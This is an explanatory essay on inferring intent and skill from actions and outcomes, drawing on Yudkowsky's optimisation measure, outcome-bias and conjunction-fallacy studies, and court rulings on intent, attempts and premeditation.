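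The same arithmetic seems to give an upper bound from failure. Ten failures in a row would be less than 5% likely for anyone with a success rate above 26%. But the rate in question is the product of two things:

**P(success) = P(tries) × P(success | tries)**

This assumes that he never succeeds without trying. If he tried only half the time, a success rate of up to 52% when he tries would still be consistent with the record. If he never tried, his failures put no upper limit on his ability. A chess master who loses to his six-year-old daughter every Sunday may be losing on purpose. A pool hustler misses shots on purpose so that the other player will raise the stakes.

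Failure can even be evidence of ability. Someone who remembers nothing about an event and guesses the answers to 20 true-or-false questions about it should get about 10 right. The probability of getting at most one right by guessing is 21 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 50,000. A person who claims to remember nothing but does that badly almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use such tests to detect faked memory loss.

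### Counting in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed a way of putting a number on how much an agent achieves in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The observer counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own lights, as the one that happened. He divides this by the number of all possible outcomes, and expresses the fraction in bits:

**bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)**

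If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the result, the result counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller example, in which achieving the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits. For the intruder, choosing the one silent combination of door and night out of 240 comes to about 7.9 bits. Then taking the only crate he wanted out of 64 would add another 6 bits.

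The figure depends on which outcomes the observer counts. A program that has to print the smallest whole number it can, starting from zero, can just print 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and about 66 if it has room for twenty, though the task is equally easy in both cases. The observer also has to decide how likely each outcome would have been without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls this the default distribution, which can be read as what we'd expect if the agent did nothing. For a burglary, a better default might be what an uninformed burglar would do. If half of uninformed burglars would pick the dark side of the building anyway, the intruder's 7.9 bits drop to 5.9.

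A worse difficulty is that the observer needs to know what the agent wanted. Yudkowsky raises this himself. If 30 coin tosses give a jumble of heads and tails, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that jumble? Any particular sequence has a probability of about 1 in a billion, so it would count as 30 bits for a mind that wanted it.

Yudkowsky answers that we should suppose a mind only when describing what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the whole description of what happens, including what happens next. With the jumbled tosses, stating the goal takes as many bits as listing the tosses, so the description gets no shorter. A coin that always comes up heads is like Dennett's lectern, since we can already predict it without supposing a goal. On Yudkowsky's account, the idea of a goal is useful when we can't predict the steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final result.

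Yudkowsky also says that highly optimised events are strong evidence for something that optimises. A commenter on his essay objects that this considers only how likely the event is by chance, and not how likely it is if an optimiser is at work. If we knew that any optimiser at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence *against* there being one, even though chance would do as well only 1 time in 1,024. The objection is right. For example, if we find an unsigned record of a chess game whose loser played better than 1,023 out of 1,024 people moving pieces at random, we have good reason to think the loser wasn't a grandmaster.

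Bits measure results, so a lucky result scores as high as a skilled one. A man who wins a lottery of 16.8 million tickets with a single ticket has achieved 24 bits, far more than the intruder, without any skill. Another comment notes that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky suggests that an observer who knows the likely consequences of each plan, and how much the agent values them, could measure the plan instead of the result. The observer would work out what fraction of the possible plans have an expected value at least as high as that of the chosen plan. This measure is much closer to means-end fit, and buying a lottery ticket would score badly on it.

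### Predicting the result without the moves

In another essay from the same week, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, who had recently retired as the world's leading chess player, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can't tell the two apart by their moves. He would predict the same next move for both, the best one he himself can see. He expresses his belief that Kasparov is better by predicting that Kasparov will win the game.

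Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport through a city he doesn't know, with a friend driving. He can't predict any of the friend's turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To be confident of that, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads.

One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path and reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader answered convincingly that someone who knew how the ball was likely to bounce at each point could predict, without reference to any goal, that it would reach the bottom. But a weak player who knew how likely Kasparov was to make each move would still need to know that he was trying to win in order to predict that he would.

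An observer who is less skilled than the agent often can't judge the plan at all and has to rely on its results, which depend partly on luck. For example, a detective who has never picked a lock can't tell an elegant method from a clumsy one, but he can count how many locks were opened.

### The successes we hear about

If 1,000 people with no particular skill each try something that has a 1% chance of working, about 10 will succeed, and only those 10 will be interviewed.

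If one person in the 1,000 has the skill, and it gives her a 50% chance of success, the successes will include an average of 0.5 skilled people and 9.99 unskilled ones. Someone who has succeeded once therefore has about a 5% chance of being the skilled one. If everyone who succeeded tries again, the averages fall to 0.25 and about 0.1, and someone who has succeeded twice has about a 71% chance of being skilled. The second attempt is so informative because the observer picked out the person before it happened.

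An old swindle works on people who see only one record of forecasts. A man writes to 1,024 investors, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to those who got the correct forecast and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one investor has received ten correct forecasts in a row. This looks to her like a 10-bit feat of prediction because she has no way of knowing about the other 1,023 investors.

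Selection can also make people look less able than they are. Detectives mostly meet the burglars they catch, so they may well come to think of burglars as careless.

Even without such tricks, people tend to credit success to the person. In a computer game described in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, participants attributed wins to the player more than they did losses. The difference was about half a standard deviation when they judged their own play and about one when they judged somebody else's. According to *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, past results also affect what people expect when they can see that chance alone decides the next result. This doesn't necessarily mean that they attribute the results to skill. As the paper points out, someone might expect to keep winning because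 she believes in lasting luck.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. This condition is essential because results are otherwise often fair evidence of a decision's quality. If a surgeon operates and the patient dies, an outsider may reasonably suspect that the surgeon had seen warning signs. If the outsider already has all of the surgeon's information, the death provides no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

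In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that caused him pain and kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. When the operation succeeded, the average rating of the decision was 0.85, and when the man died it was −0.05.

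Across seven such pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher on average. But students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, and some said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision higher when the outcome was good, by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient had made it. The gap in the original study was 0.21 to 0.53, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the students in that study saw both versions. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a gap of 0.64, with a wide margin of error. So telling a detective to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough. It would be better to have him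 judge the plan in writing before he learns whether it worked.

A related error, *hindsight bias*, makes observers too ready to say that an agent must have seen a result coming. Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed to others who didn't know. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* applies the idea to critics of intelligence failures, who exaggerate how well they would have done themselves and play down the ambiguity the analysts faced.

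### Credit for plans and credit for results

Judging a decision differs somewhat from judging a person's intelligence. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) showed 12 people short films of a mouse looking for food in a maze and had them rate its intelligence from 1 to 5. The viewers evidently judged how the mice searched. Mice that searched efficiently were rated 4.7 when they found the food quickly and 4.6 when they were unlucky, while mice that searched less efficiently but went to the right place early were rated 3.9.

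A second experiment, with 30 people online, gave a less clear result. On average, people rated the efficient mice 4.5 when the mice were lucky and 4.1 when they were unlucky, and rated the lucky but less efficient mice 4.3. The difference between lucky and unlucky efficient mice came from 11 people, who rated the lucky ones about a point and a half higher. Luck made no difference to how the other 19 rated an efficient mouse.

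The researchers made a mouse look lucky by programming it with the food's location, which viewers were supposed to think it didn't know. On screen, an informed mouse and a lucky one look the same. A detective faces the same problem with an intruder who ignores six rows of shelving and walks straight to the right crate in the seventh. That was the best possible route if he knew where the crate was, but a poor way to search if he didn't. The route alone can't show whether he was informed or lucky.

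*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) reports three further experiments with a maze search task. Any hidden square in this kind of maze is equally likely to contain the exit, so even the most sensible search can take a long time (*Approximate planning in spatial search*). People used both the planning and the outcome when they rated intelligence, and they still judged the planning when the film ended before the outcome. How much weight they gave to each was related to their cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and check the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers suggest that people judge by plans when they have enough information and can spare the mental effort, and otherwise judge by outcomes.

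### Clumsy, harmless or both

So far, the agent's goal has been fixed, and the observer has had to infer only the agent's ability. Usually the observer is unsure of both, and evidence about one affects what the observer can infer about the other.

Suppose a firm has given an alarm technician notice. The night after he services a door, a small fire starts in the wiring and goes out by itself. He may have tried to burn the building down and bungled it, or he may have been careless with a wire. The table uses invented figures for a million visits by technicians in his position, assuming that 1% of them want a fire, 30% are clumsy, and the two are unrelated.

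| Technician | Visits | Chance of a fire that goes out | Such fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a fire, skilled | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| Wants a fire, clumsy | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Doesn't want one, skilled | 693,000 | 0.1% | 693 |
| Doesn't want one, clumsy | 297,000 | 1% | 2,970 |

Of the 5,303 fires, 1,640 (about 31%) are failed arson. If the technician turns out to be highly skilled, only the first and third rows matter, and the probability that he wanted a fire falls to about 17%, because a skilled arsonist would seldom have failed. If the warehouse had burned to the ground, his skill would instead be evidence of arson. Assuming a 90% chance that a skilled arsonist succeeds and a 0.05% chance that a skilled and innocent technician causes such a blaze, the probability of arson would be about 95%. People who test language models also have to account for skill, because a model that fails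 to do harm may simply lack the ability.

Hanlon's razor, a maxim from a 1980 collection of jokes about Murphy's law, is never to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. It is right on these figures, since the clumsy and innocent technician is the most likely of the four, but mainly because malice is rare. If only 1 technician in 1,000 wanted a fire, the probability of arson would be about 4%. The razor is unreliable when malice is more common, as it may be among people who have already made threats.

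The razor also treats stupidity and malice as alternatives, although a person can have both. Suppose the detective learns for certain that the technician is clumsy. The probability that the technician wanted a fire then rises slightly, from 31% to 34%, even though clumsiness seems to explain the fire on its own. It rises because a clumsy arsonist is the sort of person who would leave a fire like this one.

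Hanlon's razor applies only when incompetence adequately explains what happened, including the direction of the errors as well as their number. Clumsiness might explain why a cashier makes ten mistakes in a month, but not why all ten are in his own favour. If honest mistakes went either way equally often, that would happen only 1 time in 1,024.

### Seeing one plan behind many acts

A group can be clumsy in a way that no single person is, because its members may not know what the others are doing. Outsiders can easily miss this. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people commonly see other governments as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) warned analysts about the same tendency and added that if they overestimate how far a foreign government follows a coherent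 plan, they will also overestimate how well they can predict it.

Observers see what a government does but rarely see the confusion behind it. They also underestimate how often unconnected acts coincide. If each of a country's five agencies independently has a 20% chance of doing something provocative in a given week, two or more will do so in about 26% of weeks. A foreign analyst would see what looks like a concerted campaign about once a month.

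A dangerous example comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order to fire without authority from Moscow, after failing to reach their own commander. President Kennedy and his advisers took the shooting as an escalation by Moscow. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had sent Kennedy a fairly conciliatory letter the night before, and a harsher message had followed that morning. Recordings of the Americans' meeting show them trying to work out why the Soviet orders had changed. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing a missile site if it shot down a plane, but he held off.

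The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace in the far north-east because its pilot had lost his way near the North Pole. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day to ask whether this was a provocation, and pointed out that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Knowing about this tendency may not reduce it much. In a book published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Heuer compares cognitive biases to optical illusions, which still look real to people who know how they work. A more practical safeguard is to look for evidence that would exist only if there had been a plan, such as messages between the people involved or preparations one of them made for what another was about to do.

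## How courts infer intent from conduct

Criminal courts have inferred intent from conduct for centuries, under stated rules. For most serious crimes, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt both what the defendant did and what he intended. Often he hasn't confessed, or he disputes the confession, so jurors have to infer his intent from his actions. Judges tell them which conclusions they may draw, and appeal courts can overturn a verdict that the evidence doesn't support.

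### Presuming that people intend what they cause

English judges used to tell jurors to presume that a person intends the natural and probable consequences of his actions. Handler (2024), in *Criminal Intent in Nineteenth-Century England*, calls this the most important rule that developed to help prove intention.

The presumption that people intend the natural consequences of their acts is sensible as a rule of thumb. Alexi's *The presumption of intent in a civil case* quotes a 1950 judgment in which Lord Denning explained that people can usually foresee these consequences, so it is usually reasonable to infer that a particular person foresaw and intended them. But he insisted that courts may draw this inference without being required to. The step from foreseeing to intending is the weaker one, because people foresee many results they aren't aiming for, such as the guard losing his job.

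Jurors had been allowed to infer intent from conduct, and *DPP v Smith* (1961) came much closer to requiring them to. According to E-Law Resources' *DPP v Smith*, a policeman jumped on the bonnet of a car to stop a man driving off with stolen goods. The driver sped away, zigzagging to get him off, and the policeman fell into the path of an oncoming car and died. The driver said he hadn't meant to hurt him. The judge told jurors to convict if a reasonable man would have realised that serious injury was likely, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was murder.

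The court attributed the beliefs of an imaginary, calmer person to the driver. A frightened man trying to escape may not think about oncoming traffic at all.

Section 8 of the UK's *Criminal Justice Act 1967* changed the rule so that a jury isn't bound to infer that someone intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. Jurors must decide from all the evidence whether he did. According to Hansard (1967), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister told MPs that the clause would reverse *Smith*. The High Court of Australia had gone further in *Smyth v. The Queen* in 1957, telling judges not to mention the presumption in such cases because it was "apt to be misleading".

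### Allowing an inference and requiring it

In 1976, 18-year-old David Sandstrom confessed to a killing in Montana. The charge required that he had killed "purposely or knowingly". His lawyer argued that he had not, because of a personality disorder made worse by alcohol. The judge told the jurors that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". They convicted him, and he received a 100-year sentence.

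In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered four ways jurors might have understood the instruction that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts." A hypothetical example shows why their interpretation matters. Suppose that, judging by the act alone, there is a 90% chance that a defendant intended the death. He then produces psychiatric evidence that is six times as probable if he didn't intend it as if he did. The odds of intent fall from 9:1 to 9:6, a probability of 60%.

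| What jurors think the law tells them | Verdict on intent in this example |
|---|---|
| They may infer intent from the act | Not proved, since 60% leaves a reasonable doubt |
| They must infer it unless he produces some contrary evidence | Not proved, since he has produced some |
| They must infer it unless he shows he probably lacked it | Proved, since he has only reached 40% |
| They must infer it | Proved, whatever he produces |

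The Court unanimously reversed the decision, because reasonable jurors could have understood the sentence in either of the last two ways, and either reading would have relieved the State of having to prove intent. The Court did not object to jurors inferring intent from conduct. It quoted one of its price-fixing decisions, which accepted that an effect on prices may be good evidence of what the defendants knew, as long as jurors remain free to consider everything else.

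When the law permits an inference of intent, a judge or jury weighs the act as evidence, and its weight depends on how well other explanations account for it. Under a conclusive presumption, they must find intent once the act is proved, whatever the other explanations are.

### Results foreseen as virtually certain

Lawyers use the term *oblique intent* when someone acts for one purpose but foresees another result as virtually certain. The commentary *Woollin* repeats the example of a man at London Airport who boards a plane to Manchester solely to escape pursuit. Reaching Manchester is a side effect by Duff's test of failure, because his escape would succeed just as well if the plane landed in Leeds. But on the view the commentary describes, he intends to go to Manchester because he is morally certain to arrive there.

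The Lords took a long time to decide how certain the result had to be. When they upheld Mrs Hyam's murder conviction by three votes to two, the three in the majority used different tests. One required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk. In a later case, two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed a taxi driver who was taking another miner to work. They said they had only meant to block the road and frighten the miner. The judge asked jurors whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence", and they convicted the two men of murder. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the Lords agreed that the guidance behind the judge's question was misleading because it left out probability.

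The House of Lords held in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) that jurors could find that a defendant intended serious harm he didn't want only if he realised it was virtually certain to result from his actions. A man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to cause serious harm. The trial judge told jurors they could find intent if the man had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords ruled that this standard was too low and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter.

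This test involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse: how likely the defendant thought the result was, and how sure the jurors are that he thought so. The test isn't met if the jurors are certain that he foresaw a 60% chance of serious injury, or if they think there is a 60% chance that he foresaw serious injury as virtually certain.

The law is less clear on whether foreseeing a virtually certain result *is* intending it or is only evidence of intending it. Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that such a result "is an intended result". But the Court of Appeal later held that *Woollin* had not made this a rule of law, according to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. On that view, jurors may find intent from such foresight but don't have to.

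If we separate aims from side effects, the Court of Appeal was closer to the truth. Boarding the plane is excellent evidence that the man knew where he was going, but it leaves open whether he wanted to get there. There may be good reasons to punish people equally whether they wanted a result or only knew it would follow, but a murder verdict then doesn't establish what the defendant was aiming at.

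### The match and the haystack

When somebody interrupts a plan, there may be no harmful result to reason from, so jurors have to judge where the actions were heading.

The New Zealand judge John Salmond proposed a strict test in *R v Barker* (1924). The New Zealand Herald (1924) reported that Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him, that police had stopped the meeting, and that Barker had then admitted he intended to commit an offence. Under Salmond's test, which the case note *Proximity in Criminal Attempts* traces to his 1902 textbook, an act is an attempt only if the act itself shows the criminal purpose. If the act looks innocent, other evidence of that purpose, including the defendant's own statements, can't make it an attempt.

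Salmond illustrated the test with a man who plans to burn a haystack. If he only buys matches, he hasn't attempted arson, because people buy matches for many reasons. If he takes the matches to the stack, lights one, and blows it out when he sees that someone is watching, he has attempted it. Buying matches and lighting one at the stack both serve the plan, but only lighting one there is unlikely for someone with no such plan. Blowing out the match is especially informative, because a man who only wanted a light would have little reason to stop when he noticed a witness.

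In 1934 the Cambridge lawyer J. W. C. Turner compared this way of judging an attempt to stopping a film that shows only the man's actions and asking the audience what he is trying to do. But there may be better evidence of his intent than his actions. Glanville Williams, another criminal lawyer, imagined that the man by the haystack fills his pipe before he strikes the match, which gives the match an innocent explanation. If the man remarks that he is about to burn the stack, his intent is clear, but Salmond's test excludes that remark.

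Real cases had equally odd results. In the New Zealand case *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955), a man climbed into someone else's car and admitted that he was going to steal the battery. He was not guilty of attempting to steal it, because a person might get into a car for an innocent reason. The act also had to show an intent to commit the particular crime. By that standard, the intruder in the warehouse doorway hasn't yet attempted to steal the documents, whatever he has told his friends.

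Salmond's test accounted for rival explanations and gave some protection against false confessions. But it used the act to answer two separate questions, what the defendant intended and how far he had got, and it excluded good evidence of intent.

How far a defendant got matters apart from what it shows about intent. Jacobs (2011), in *Crossing the Line into Crime*, explains that the law doesn't usually punish preparation because someone at an early stage may still change their mind. In 1982, New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that would-be robbers with balaclavas and loaded air rifles had not yet attempted a robbery when police stopped their car a mile from the post office, although nobody doubted their plan. The court added that separate acts of preparation don't become something different when added together. That may be right about how far the robbers had got, but it would be wrong about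 their purpose. Many people own a balaclava or an air rifle, but few drive towards a post office with both, so the combination is stronger evidence of a planned robbery than either item alone.

New Zealand dropped Salmond's test in 1961. Under section 72 of its Crimes Act, quoted in Briggs's *Criminal Attempts* (2018), an act closely enough connected with the intended offence can be an attempt even if no act unequivocally shows the intent.

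### Steps that back up other evidence

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, offers a compromise. Under section 5.01, someone who hasn't finished a crime can be guilty of attempting it if he has taken a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate his criminal purpose, but it doesn't have to prove that purpose by itself. In the case of the car battery, the man's admission would have counted under the Code, and the court would have asked how strongly climbing into the car supported it.

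The Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt* adopts this test, and its official commentary lists conduct that might be enough, such as lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place, breaking in, and having materials that are made for the crime or have no lawful use in the circumstances. The spanner that fits only the bolts on the document cage would strongly corroborate a plan to open it. In one Hawaii case, a court found too little evidence that a defendant who had methamphetamine had taken a substantial step towards distributing it, because nothing showed that the defendant had negotiated, offered or agreed to supply the drug, which could have been for personal use.

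Hawaii courts also judge the step by the circumstances the defendant believed existed. A man who shoots a tree stump, thinking it is a person, can be guilty of attempted murder, so jurors may need evidence of what he believed as well as what he wanted.

New Zealand courts now consider evidence of intent when deciding whether an act went beyond preparation. In *Johnston v R*, a father found a man in dark clothing, carrying a torch, in the back yard near the building where his 16-year-old daughter slept. There was evidence that the man had watched the house for weeks. He said he had come to commit burglary, and his clothes, torch and watching were consistent with either burglary or an attack on the girl. To show that he had come to attack her, the prosecution relied on two earlier convictions for sexual offences and on what acquaintances said he had told them about teenage girls.

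New Zealand's Supreme Court reasoned that judges can classify an act more confidently "in the context of a known plan" (quoted in Oxford University Press, 2018). This works if the evidence for the plan is independent of the act. If jurors infer the plan from the man's presence in the yard, and then treat his presence as more sinister because of the plan, they count the same evidence twice. Johnston's past was independent evidence, but it mainly raised the prior probability of one goal. It was much weaker evidence of what he meant to do that night. The Court of Appeal had ordered a retrial because the judge's summing-up left open that he might not have intended an attack on that occasion, and a second jury also convicted him.

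### Planning, motive and manner

In California, premeditated murder is first-degree murder, so jurors sometimes have to distinguish a planned killing from one that the killer intended but decided on in a sudden rage.

In *People v. Anderson* (1968), a cab driver had killed his partner's ten-year-old daughter, inflicting more than 60 wounds. The prosecution argued that locked doors, lowered blinds, an attempt to clean up the blood, and the conflicting stories he told the family showed premeditation. The California Supreme Court disagreed and reduced the conviction to second-degree murder. It sorted the evidence that had been enough to prove premeditation in earlier cases into planning, motive and manner of killing.

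*Planning* covers the defendant's earlier acts directed towards the killing. Of the three, it is the closest to means-end fit, and it is strong evidence when someone acting on impulse would have had no reason to do the same. In an earlier case, *Hillery*, a man parked near a girl's house, entered secretly, covered her head, tied her hands and dragged her to a ditch, where he stabbed her. The court called this very strong evidence of planning. But he cut the cord in her house and used her own scissors, and getting her alone would have served other crimes as well. His acts clearly show that he had a plan, but less clearly that it included killing her from the beginning.

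The court looked for *motive* in the defendant's earlier dealings with the victim. It affects how probable the goal was before anyone considers the killing itself. Motive alone is weak evidence of a planned murder, because a grudge also makes a sudden violent quarrel more likely.

*Manner* means that the killing was so exact that the killer must have been following a design. The court contrasted a single stab to the chest with an indiscriminate attack that leaves both deep and superficial wounds. It held that brutality alone never proves premeditation. Sixty wounds are at least as probable in a frenzy as in a planned killing, so they don't favour planning. The lies and the cleaning up don't favour it either, because someone who has killed on impulse also wants to avoid being caught. The girl's brother testified that the locked doors were nothing unusual.

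The court said it typically upheld first-degree verdicts when there was evidence of planning, motive and manner. Otherwise it required either extremely strong evidence of planning, or evidence of motive together with either planning or manner.

Later courts have treated this as guidance rather than a formula. In *People v. Perez* (1992), the California Supreme Court called the categories descriptive, not normative. It also treated blood in a kitchen drawer as evidence of premeditation, because it suggested that the killer had gone to find another knife when his first one broke. But looking for a replacement is better evidence of persistence than of forethought.

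Another judgment, which Alexi quotes, discusses a man who killed a woman with a hammer and claimed he had acted in uncontrolled rage. He had either put the hammer within reach beforehand or fetched it from the garage during an argument, intending to kill her while she slept. The court accepted either version as planning and found a possible motive in his selling her belongings. It upheld the verdict even though the manner of killing showed no design and, as the court admitted, other inferences were possible.

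The court could do this because the three categories are for reviewing a verdict. Appeal judges ask whether reasonable jurors could have found premeditation, which is an easier standard to meet than persuading the judges themselves. A conviction upheld on appeal is therefore weaker evidence of a plan than it may seem.

### Reasonable doubt without numbers

These rules are good at making people look for rival explanations. Section 8 requires jurors to consider all the evidence, *Sandstrom* leaves them free to believe the defendant's account, and *Anderson* stops them from treating the brutality of a killing as evidence of planning. But the rules seldom tell jurors how much more probable the evidence must be under one explanation than under another. "Strongly corroborative" could mean a likelihood ratio of 5 or 500. Hawaii's commentary accepts that its test is imprecise and argues that the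 subject doesn't allow a more precise one.

Judges have reason to distrust probability calculations. In *People v. Collins*, also decided in 1968, a California prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities for a robber's beard, his companion's ponytail, their yellow car and other details, and told jurors there was only a 1 in 12 million chance that another couple would match. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Nobody had shown that the figures were right or that the details were independent, and even a correct figure would not have been the probability that the defendants were innocent.

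Jurors still have to combine the evidence somehow, even without numbers. Suppose the prosecution has to prove that the intruder knew about the alarm. Jurors would convict at a probability of 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. If 1 intruder in 100 knows about the alarm, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or 1,881. This intruder's choice of door has a likelihood ratio of only 216, so they would need further independent evidence about nine times as probable if he knew as if he didn't.

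The starting figure is the hardest part to justify in a courtroom. The presumption of innocence bars jurors from treating the charge as evidence, but it doesn't specify whether they should start from 1 informed intruder in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Starting from 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 raises the likelihood ratio they need from 1,881 to 18,981.

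## Judging whether a reported chain of actions happened

Jurors who ask whether the intruder knew about the alarm are assuming there was an intruder. Suppose there is no film, and the only witness is the night guard. He says he watched from an upstairs window that overlooks both the yard and the warehouse floor. In his account, a man waited in the loading bay until the guard finished his round, then crossed to the one door that wouldn't set off the alarm and opened it. The man walked past the electronics, unbolted the document cage and picked out a crate. Then he carried it out the same way and drove off in a van.

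If the guard is right, those eight steps reveal a good deal about the man's purpose. But this is a reported chain of actions, meaning the detective knows of it only through somebody's account. The guard may have misremembered parts of it, or stolen the crate himself and made up the man.

### Eight steps at 90% each

Suppose the detective thinks each of the eight steps is 90% likely to have happened. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them happened is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. By this reasoning, any story becomes doubtful once it is long enough.

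The steps of a plan are not independent, though. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step *given the steps before it*:

**P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …**

A man who has waited for the guard to pass and crossed to the silent door will almost certainly try to open it. If the first step has a probability of 0.9 and each of the seven later steps has a probability of 0.99 given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a probability of about 84%.

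The steps also depend on each other because they all come from the guard. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he saw everything he describes and a 10% chance that he made it all up. Then each step has a probability of 90%, and so does the whole chain. At the other extreme, if he never gets more than one step wrong, the eight 10% chances of error add up to 80%, and the chain has a probability of only 20%. So if the detective knows only that each step is 90% likely, he can conclude only that the whole chain is between 20% and 90% likely.

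Treating steps as unrelated is a bigger mistake when they are unusual. Suppose a strange van stands at the gate on 1 night in 100, and the cage is found unbolted after 1 night in 200. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on 1 night in 20,000. But if a planned burglary happens on 1 night in 1,000, and half of these burglaries involve both a strange van and an unbolted cage, the two coincide on at least 1 night in 2,000. Multiplying the separate probabilities makes the combination look at least ten times rarer than it is.

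### Inventors make plans too

A shared plan makes a chain of actions more probable, but that doesn't mean a report of a well-planned chain is probably true. Someone who invents a burglary to explain a missing crate works backwards from the loss, adding steps that lead to it, so the invented plan will usually fit its goal very well.

The detective therefore has three hypotheses to compare. The guard may have seen a planned burglary. He may have seen a man whose actions only happened to fit together, such as the drunk former porter on his old round. Or he may have invented the whole story. The figures in the table are made up, and a "neat chain" is a report in which every step serves the theft.

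| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a neat chain | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and planned | 30% | 60% | 0.180 | 52.2% |
| True and coincidental | 50% | 1% | 0.005 | 1.4% |
| Invented | 20% | 80% | 0.160 | 46.4% |

The neat chain would be 60 times as likely under a real plan as under a coincidence. But it would be a third more likely under an invented story than under a real plan, because real burglars sometimes lose their way or change their minds. The good fit should therefore make the detective surer that somebody planned the events if they happened, but lower his probability that they happened from 80% to about 54%.

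The second effect depends on the figures assumed. If people inventing a plan produced a neat chain only 30% of the time, a neat chain would favour a real plan over an invented one by 2 to 1. But a ratio anywhere near 60 to 1 is unlikely, because making the steps fit is the easiest part of inventing a plan.

### Why a motive makes a story easier to believe

People tend to believe a story whose parts explain one another, even when this means breaking the basic rule of probability that adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable. "The man took the crate for revenge" can't be more probable than "the man took the crate", because the second claim also covers the cases in which he took it for other reasons.

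In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a "Mr P." to 171 students. He was a meek, somewhat secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and he was under police investigation. The students ranked four possible findings of the investigation by probability. One finding was that he had killed one of his employees, and for half the students it added that he did so to stop the employee talking to the police.

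Students gave the killing an average rank of 2.90 when it was described with a motive and 3.17 when it was described alone, where 1 is the most probable. The difference is small, but it was clearer when the killing was compared with the finding that Mr P. was a drug addict. Half of the students who read about the motive thought the killing was more likely than the addiction, compared with 23% of those who read only about the killing.

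Another of their experiments suggests that people misjudge a combination more often when its parts are connected. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, and so didn't help to explain the heart attack, only 29% made the mistake.

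Dulany and Hilton (1991) argue in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that answers like these are fallacious only if people take the shorter statement literally. A student who sees "he has had a heart attack" next to "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" might reasonably assume that the first man is 55 or younger.

That can't explain the answers about Mr P., because no student saw both versions of the killing. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point about a similar experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations, and their average was 0.47%.

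A better defence is that the longer versions suggested a motive people hadn't considered. Students who read only about the killing may not have thought of any reason for a meek importer to kill someone, in which case they were the ones who made the mistake. The practical danger is the same, because if the guard adds that the man had a grudge against the firm, his story will sound more likely even though one more thing now has to be true.

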